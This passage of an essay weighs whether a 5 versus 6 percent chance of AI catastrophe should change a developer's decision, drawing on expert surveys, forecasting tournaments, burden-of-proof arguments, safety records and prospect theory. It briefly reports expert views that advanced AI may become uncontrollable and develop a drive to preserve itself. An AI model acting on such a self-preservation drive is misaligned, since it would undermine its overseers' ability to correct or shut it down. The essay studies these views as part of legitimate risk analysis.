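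The rival's director can reason the same way. He may believe that his machine has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that hers has a 6 percent chance, and that she will almost certainly build. Each then builds to protect the world from the other, although the world would have faced neither risk if both had abstained. Her decision to enter can also make the rival more likely to build and leave both with less time for testing, which could raise her own risk from 5 percent to 6 and erase her advantage.

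Bostrom gives some support for building when he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less scrupulous developers. But he finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because it stays ahead and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's most advanced AI stopped improving. A director with a lead like that can use some of it to make her machine safer before she has to decide whether to build it. Bostrom thinks leads between companies are much shorter, only a few months.

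Each developer also has reasons to underestimate its own risk, because it knows its own safeguards better than its rival's and wants to go ahead. An error of one point is enough to make a useful intervention useless. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, presumably because a developer with a safer machine may launch it sooner.

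For these reasons, a one-point advantage is too small in practice to justify building. A much larger advantage could justify it on the basis of expected deaths. But someone who thinks it wrong to impose such a risk on people without their consent could still refuse to build, and hold the rival responsible for its own actions.

### What would a credible estimate be worth?

In reply to *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, the commenter who would rather have credible values for p(doom) than billions of dollars wrote that such forecasts are critical to dividing budgets between causes. The commenter said they also affect the decision whether to race a rival, how long developers will delay a release for safety testing, and whether researchers bother to prepare in advance.

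The commenter quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, on how much the difficulty of making AI safe matters. If good arguments showed that making AI safe would take "heroic coordination", Karnofsky would put a great deal of talent and money into persuading people and getting them to cooperate. If good arguments showed that it would not, he could put them into speeding up the countries and laboratories most likely to use the technology wisely. These policies are nearly opposite, so money spent after misjudging the difficulty could do harm.

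The post's author replied that they would want to fund every project possible whether p(doom) was 1, 10 or 99 percent, with more money for the more promising ones. Knowing how much a project can change the risk would be more useful than knowing the risk itself.

A safeguard that removes one percentage point of risk prevents 83 million expected deaths whether the risk starts at 6 percent or 60, and the value of a year's delay likewise depends on how much it reduces the risk. But people often can't estimate the reduction without estimating the level, because safety work tends to remove a share of the risk. Halving a 6 percent risk removes three points, which would justify a delay of up to four years at 0.75 points a year. Halving a 0.6 percent risk removes 0.3 points, which would justify less than five months. The level also matters for budgets, because a government with hospitals to pay for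 can't fund everything. In Jones's central case, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk nearly doubles when the risk rises from 0.5 percent to 1 percent.

The author's other answer is that any figure above 1 percent is enough to tell which policies help. This fails for the director and her rival, as it does for a government deciding whether to race.

Still, most of the commenter's examples need only a rough figure. Nobody would move from Karnofsky's first policy to his second because an estimate fell from 6 percent to 5. The forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks whether people need to know only which side of some threshold the risk is on, its order of magnitude, or something more precise. Its author notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10, and isn't sure that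 this changed Carlsmith's recommendations. The increase need not have changed them if he was recommending more work on safety in either case.

The commenter asked for values that were "robust" and "broadly credible", and much of their usefulness would depend on other people believing them. If the director and her rival accepted the same estimates for both machines, they could not each think their own was safer, and at least one of them could no longer use that as an argument for building. A private estimate would not have this effect, even if it were accurate to the percentage point.

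## Can anyone tell a 5 percent chance from a 6 percent chance?

So far we have assumed that the director's safety team has the right figures. In practice, someone has to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and published estimates for AI run from almost zero to almost certain. One percentage point is tiny compared with that range. But to apply the argument for refusing, we only need estimates good enough to show which side of the threshold the risk is on.

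### How far apart the estimates are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which each AI researcher saw only one of three versions of the question. All three versions concerned human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
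| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median for all the ways AI could destroy humanity, even though losing control of AI is only one of those ways and so can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism presumably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Wording affected the forecasts of human-level AI even more. Researchers put a 50 percent chance of it 17 years away when they had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

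The result also depends on which average is reported. Half the researchers in the first row said 5 percent or less, but a minority with high figures pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Because the answers vary so much, the mean is uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points either way, even with 1,321 of them. The survey therefore can't measure the researchers' average opinion to the nearest percentage point, let alone the risk itself.

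For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chances of catastrophes far short of extinction, such as over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts gave estimates in three rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent, with a margin of error of nearly five points on each side. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their scale of harm could move some risks across the 10 percent line.

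Public figures disagree even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists estimates of 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70 percent from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

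These people aren't all answering the same question. Williams gave a figure for the next three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, while Irving gave no time limit. Some people count only extinction as doom, and others include the collapse of civilization. Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

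Guesses of this kind are easy to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, about six times the difference between 5 and 6 percent. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

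Kauk did find near agreement among 241 language models. Their median answer to the survey question was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But he thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published polls, so their agreement is not evidence about the risk.

### Do the people who know more agree?

If better-informed people converged on a figure, we could use theirs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first camp knew less about the concepts that safety researchers use, and Field suggests that this unfamiliarity explains some of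 the scepticism.

The evidence for that is thin. Field asked, for instance, about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The division into camps is more believable than the explanation for it. That division also suggests that an average of expert opinion may match neither camp's view of AI.

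Discussion doesn't seem to help much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the earlier version of their essay. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others.

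The Forecasting Research Institute got 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. If the threshold for refusing to proceed were 1 percent, the two groups would reach opposite verdicts, and neither would need to tell a 5 percent chance from a 6 percent chance.

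The track records of specialists and superforecasters don't show which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is some evidence against low risk estimates that relied on slow progress, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

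### Where could a reliable figure come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability. They object to governments acting on estimates that nobody can justify to those the resulting policies would harm, such as companies barred from releasing their models openly. They consider each way a forecaster might justify a figure and find that none works for extinction from AI.

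Induction requires a record of similar cases. Car insurers have one, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' estimates might still vary by 20 percent depending on which past data they use. A 6 percent chance is 20 percent larger than a 5 percent chance, so even an insurer with plenty of accident records might have trouble telling the two apart. For AI, forecasters have had to use cases such as the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, which provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

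Deduction requires a theory that people can trust. Asteroids are the one existential risk for which this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. These calculations rest on much less reliable assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

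That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". When they read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, they found the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

People sometimes trust a forecaster because of past successes, as they might trust a doctor who can't fully explain a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. Showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

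This objection is very strong against anyone who claims to tell a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The statistics are much easier around 5 percent. If a forecaster says 5 percent for events that really happen 6 percent of the time, then after 3,000 of them about 180 will have happened instead of 150, a bigger gap than luck would usually explain. So people can learn to tell 5 percent from 6 percent where similar events keep happening, but they can't get that practice with human extinction.

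Averaging many forecasts doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the shared errors mostly make the estimates too high, because people go into AI research believing that AI will change the world, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk but leave them aside, since in their view the people who want restrictions have to justify the figures. That is a weak reason for looking at only one side of the evidence, because an estimate can be too low, as the forecasts of AI progress were, no matter who has to justify it.

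A decision by expected value requires the mean of the probabilities a forecaster has in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that standard scoring rules reward a forecaster with a wide range in mind for reporting this mean, which can be much higher than the median. So one of the supposed upward errors is not an error for this purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also turn out well if the risk is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that a figure of 10 percent is poorly supported, but that doesn't make 0.01 percent any better supported.

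The philosopher Huw Price goes further in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgments, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. Price draws a comparison with criminal trials, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He thinks the heavier burden falls on those who dismiss a risk of extinction, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it.

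Price's principle is about when to take a risk seriously, not when to refuse to proceed. A captain needs very little evidence of icebergs to post a lookout, but more to cancel the voyage. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to small precautions like the lookout. Their dispute with people like Price is over precautions that require large sacrifices, where each side puts the burden of proof on whoever risks what that side considers the worse mistake.

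### Applying a limit to an uncertain figure

Suppose a regulator has set a 1 percent limit on the chance of extinction from the director's machine, and thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. To decide whether the machine passes, the regulator could compare the limit with the mean of the possible figures or with an upper bound on them, or could require the director to prove that the true figure is low enough.

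The mean is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05 percent, so the machine fails, even though there is an even chance that its risk is a tenth of the limit. The director might call this unfair, but the mean is the right figure for a single decision about expected deaths. If 1,000 planets each switched on such a machine, half with the low risk and half with the high one, the low-risk machines would destroy half a planet on average and the high-risk machines would destroy 50. The total is 50.5, the same as if every machine had a 5.05 percent risk.

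The mean of 0.1 percent and 10 percent is about 5 percent, which is not what most people would guess. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude would put the middle at 1 percent, right on the limit. The mean is about five times that because it depends almost entirely on the high figure. If the low figure were one in a billion, the mean would still be about 5 percent.

In this example, two people could agree on both possible figures and still disagree over 5 and 6 percent because of a small difference in confidence. If the regulator were 60 percent confident in the high figure instead of 50, the mean would rise from 5.05 to 6.04 percent. To get the mean below 1 percent, the director would have to reduce that confidence to below one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

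Under an upper-bound rule, the regulator might require 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent. The high figure could then have a weight of at most 5 percent, so in this case the rule is stricter than using the mean. In other cases it is more lenient. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the machine's risk is 50 percent and a 96 percent chance that it is 0.1 percent. The machine passes, although its mean risk is 2.1 percent. An upper bound ignores how far the risk might exceed it, so a regulator who uses one should also check the mean.

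While the evidence is this poor, whether a machine is allowed depends almost entirely on who has to prove what. If the director has to prove that the risk is below 1 percent, a machine whose risk is unknown is not allowed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no method of estimation works, this rule, like Russell's, would ban even a perfectly safe machine. If the government instead had to prove that the risk was above the limit, it could never stop a machine, however dangerous.

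If extinction is 99 times as bad as success is good, switching on a fatal machine is a mistake 99 times as bad as leaving a good one off. That is a reason to put the burden of proof on the director. A 1 percent limit on the regulator's mean estimate of the risk already does this, because she has to make the regulator 99 percent confident that everyone will survive. A further requirement of proof is easier to defend for people who think it wrong to impose risks on others without their consent, or who don't trust the regulator to estimate the mean honestly.

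### When is a better estimate worth paying for?

The director could pay for a study of the machine's risk before she gives up on it. As with Pauker and Kassirer's doctor, a study has value only if its result might change what she does. Its value depends on what she is uncertain about.

If extinction is again 99 times as bad as success is good (L = 99B), the break-even probability is 1 percent. If she knows that the risk is either 5 or 6 percent, she will refuse whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent, she would refuse without a study. A perfect study has an even chance of showing that the risk is 0.1 percent, in which case switching the machine on is worth 0.9B. The study is therefore worth 0.45B, nearly half the value of success.

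| Equally likely risks | Value of a perfect study if L = 99B | Value of a perfect study if L = 17B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 6% | 0 | 0.04B |
| 0.1% or 10% | 0.45B | 0.40B |

The last column uses the smaller loss, for which raising the risk from 5 to 6 percent changes the decision. Even then, learning whether the risk is 5 or 6 percent is worth only a tenth as much as learning whether it is 0.1 or 10 percent, because a wrong decision so close to the threshold makes little difference to the expected outcome.

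No real study is perfect. To change a refusal when L is 99B, the evidence must lower the director's confidence in the high figure from one half to below one in eleven. It must therefore be more than ten times as likely to appear if the machine is the safer kind as if it is the dangerous kind. Another survey of experts is unlikely to meet this standard, since they would probably say much what they say now whichever kind the machine is. An experiment might meet it if a dangerous machine would usually fail the test and a safer one would usually pass.

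### When the claimed chance is one in a billion

The director might instead produce a report that puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply adopt that figure. The report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and the argument may not be sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the chance of catastrophe is

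P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second part of the sum is then one in a million. The first part is only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report is, if anything, too low. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

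One influential analysis in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year, but it needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 percent, far above the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

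Ord and colleagues also work backwards from a limit on expected deaths, using CERN's Large Hadron Collider as their example. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a much bolder claim from an Oxford talk by Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a major study of the collider's safety. He spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support.

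Ord and colleagues answer the familiar objection that their reasoning would forbid everything. They argue that without a plausible mechanism, dropping a pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion report still implies a risk of about one in 10 million.

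Independent arguments can lower the figure, because a disaster would require all of them to be wrong. Mangano and Steven Giddings argue that any black holes from the collider would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

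When a good argument puts a risk at around 5 percent, correcting for the chance that the argument is flawed usually makes a negligible difference. Ord and colleagues give the example of a correction that raises a risk from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Arguments about AI are much less reliable. Suppose a team calculates a 5 percent risk, and the risk would be 20 percent if its argument were flawed. A 7 percent chance of a flaw is enough to raise the total to about 6 percent. Unlike a one-in-a-billion estimate, a 5 percent estimate can easily be too high as well as too low.

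### What a safety record can show

The Space Shuttle is a rare case where sharply different estimates of the risk of disaster could later be checked against the record. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's management told the investigating commission that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had argued for hours the day before the launch that it was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

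The shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011, and two were lost with their crews. At the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39 percent. The record therefore refutes the managers' figure, which was a thousand times lower than the engineers', and fits the engineers' figure well. But it also fits any constant risk between about 0.2 and 5 percent, so thirty years of flights were not enough to determine the risk to the nearest percentage point.

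Confirming a far smaller risk takes a far longer safety record. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how anybody can know that a critical aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours. To show this directly, a test would have to run without a failure for more than 114,000 years. Engineers instead test parts separately and combine the results. If a part fails once in 10,000 times and has a backup that fails as often, the two should fail together only once in 100 million times. This is correct only if the failures are independent, and they often aren't, as when a flock of birds hits two engines at once.

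Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because regulators rely mostly on experience, whatever their paperwork suggests. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical aircraft, which fly almost constantly. Investigators study every crash, and each new design changes so little that the old record still applies to it. But Concorde, which differed radically from other airliners, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a much worse rate than theirs.

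Reactors are more like Concorde. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, and they differ so much that the record of one type is weak evidence about another. Downer calculates that even if none had ever had an accident, their combined hours would be only a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. A short record can show that a technology is more dangerous than its designers thought, as several meltdowns have done, but it can't show that a technology is extremely safe.

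The director's machine has no record, and she can't safely start one because each launch would put everyone's life at risk. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of failure is below 5 percent, she would need 59 launches without a failure. For 6 percent, she would need 49. Ord and colleagues suggest a partial solution. If the theory behind an estimate also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, people can compare the predicted number with the actual number. This could show that a safety team's methods are badly wrong well before anyone uses them to make decisions about extinction, but even many harmless accidents would provide little evidence about whether the final risk was 5 percent or 6.

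## Do people respond to the size of a small chance?

When the safety team corrects its figure from 5 to 6 percent, hardly anyone will feel more alarmed. The director may refuse to proceed at both figures because both exceed a threshold she can defend, or only because they feel alike. Psychologists and economists have measured how much people's choices change when a probability changes, and the change is often much smaller than it should be.

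### How much does one more point weigh?

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people actually choose between gambles. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each gain or loss by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight rises steeply just above zero, slowly in the middle, and steeply again just below certainty. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use this formula for losses:

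w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The median estimate among their participants was 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Chance of the loss | Weight | Weight added by the last percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 1.4 |
| 6% | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 94.5% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.5 |

The step from 0 to 5 percent counts more than eight times as much as the step from 5 to 6, although it is only five times as large. But the sixth point still adds 1.3 points of weight, more than the one point of probability it stands for. So prospect theory can explain why the sixth point seems small beside the first five, but it doesn't predict that people will ignore it. (Buchak's theory, which treats a similar pattern as rational, gives weights of 9.8 and 11.6 percent if the director uses the squared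 weight.)

These figures come from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money on a computer. The median student thought a 5 percent chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95 percent chance as bad as losing $84. The formula fits reasonably well for chances between 5 and 95 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight or ignore chances below 5 percent, so the formula is a poor guide to the tiny chances that regulators of reactors and aircraft deal with.

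The general pattern has held up well. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), researchers put the original 1979 questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17. The 1992 version also makes the weight of an outcome depend on how it ranks among the others, but Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found no sign of this. Their result doesn't affect the table, because rank makes no difference when only one loss is possible.

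The weights also imply that people will pay extra to remove the last of a risk. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to have one bullet removed. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) recounts that most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. By Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the first change is worth about twice as much as the second, though both lower the chance of death by about 17 percentage points. If anything, people should pay more when there are four bullets, because they are more likely to die and have no use for the money.

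### A shock or a $20 penalty

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) that the weights depend on how much emotion an outcome arouses. They asked some people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment with some chance of a painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical chance of losing $20. Each person saw only one probability. The table compares the median payments, as reported in Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), with what the 1992 weights would predict for the $20 loss.

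| Chance | Payment to avoid the shock | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Predicted payment for the $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | $1 | $0.80 |
| 99% | $10 | $18 | $18.90 |

The payment rose 18-fold for the money, roughly as prospect theory would predict, but by less than 50 percent for the shock. The median payment to avoid a certain shock was apparently $19.86, so people found the two outcomes about equally bad when certain. Someone who would pay $20 to avoid a certain shock should pay about 20 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of one, but the median person offered 35 times that.

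Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. It differs from overestimating the chance, since someone can know that a plane crash is very unlikely and still refuse to fly. Sunstein thinks it isn't fully rational to treat a 1 percent chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99 percent chance, or even to a 10 percent chance. The wide-range claim, that chances of 1 and 90 percent call for the same verdict, sounds very much like what he is criticising.

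But people's choices can depend on probability even when their feelings don't. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, people offered less for risky investments when losses were more likely, but reported about the same amount of worry. The director could likewise feel the same about 5 and 6 percent and still handle the two figures correctly.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the shock study with students at Harvard Law School, this time asking how much they would demand to accept a shock. Students who named a price below the experimenters' would be paid the experimenters' price, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. For a shock straight after class, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance. For a shock a year later, it was $100 if certain and $50 if there was a 1 percent chance. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference.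 With only 12 to 23 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a doubling of the price, but it would probably have detected a hundredfold difference.

The evidence that emotion causes the insensitivity is weaker. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred a less emotional prize when they were sure to get it, and a more emotional one when the chance of winning was small. Klein, Vianello and colleagues' *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, did not replicate that result. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, records a small effect in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87, where 1 means no effect. *Many Labs 2* tested the prizes and not the shocks, so it doesn't refute the figures in the table, but it does count against the general theory that Rottenstreich and Hsee used to explain them.

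### Paying for safety

People respond weakly to differences between small risks even when the question isn't meant to frighten them. In one of the studies Sunstein reviews, people said they would pay only 20 percent more to lower their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the larger reduction gives three times as much protection. If payments kept rising at that rate, people would pay about 3 percent more to remove a 6 percent risk than a 5 percent one, when they should pay about 20 percent more.

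In another study, the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks, and few people know how to judge such a number on its own. Showing people several risks together doesn't help much. In a study that did so, more than 40 percent of people would pay the same for very different reductions in their risk of death.

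The break-even calculations for AI use a value of life. If economists took that value from surveys like these, it would depend on which risk the survey asked about. In the injury study, preventing an injury looks 2.5 times as valuable when the value is calculated from the smaller reduction in risk instead of the larger one. Pay for dangerous work is probably a better source because, as Sunstein suggests, markets may respond to differences that most individuals overlook.

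He also asked 83 law students at Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and he and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment with 67 at Harvard. Each student was given a risk of either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Mean payment | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
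|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 |
| Harvard, gruesome | $212 | $250 |

No group came close to paying ten times as much to remove a risk ten times larger. The form of the question is part of the reason. The highest possible answer was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not choose $1,000 for the larger one. The gruesome description seems to have made students even less sensitive to probability, clearly at Harvard, though the effect at Chicago was not statistically significant.

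Some of this insensitivity may have a moral explanation. In a study of nuclear waste and household radon, people reacted the same way to a one in 100,000 risk from the waste as to a one in a million risk, but they did distinguish between risks from radon. Somebody else imposes the risk from nuclear waste, whereas radon seeps naturally into people's own basements. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, more or less regardless of the probability. People who think it is wrong to impose risks without consent would consider this complaint reasonable. But this doesn't explain the shock experiments, where nobody imposed a risk on anyone else.

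People also tend to treat risks as either safe or unsafe. Many will pay nothing to insure against a risk below some level, but far more than the expected loss once the risk is above it. This resembles a risk threshold, except that nobody has justified where it lies. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was one in 4 million per trip, 90 percent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. That chance adds up to 1 percent over 40,000 trips.

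### What risk from AI would people accept?

Russell and Häggström both make claims about how much risk from AI people would accept, but neither has a survey to support him. There seems to be no good survey of what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. Pollsters have instead asked how likely people think a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or what governments should do.

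In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers. Both groups rated existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilization, as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. People can therefore distinguish likelihood from impact when asked about each separately. Voters also wanted slower AI development than the experts did, but the researchers did not ask them how low the risk would have to be before they wanted it to speed up.

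A more recent poll suggests that people can believe in a large risk and hardly respond to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, though this comparison is very rough because the figures are rounded. Some people may also have called extinction likely without meaning much by it, or have thought that politicians could do nothing about it.

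*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar result from campaigners, who tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing every demographic group, and messages about dangers to jobs and children were the most effective. The paper suggests that this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death. Sunstein's account allows for both overreaction and underreaction, since people who neglect probability may also treat a substantial risk as if it didn't exist. But the results count against the assumption that the thought of extinction always makes people overreact.

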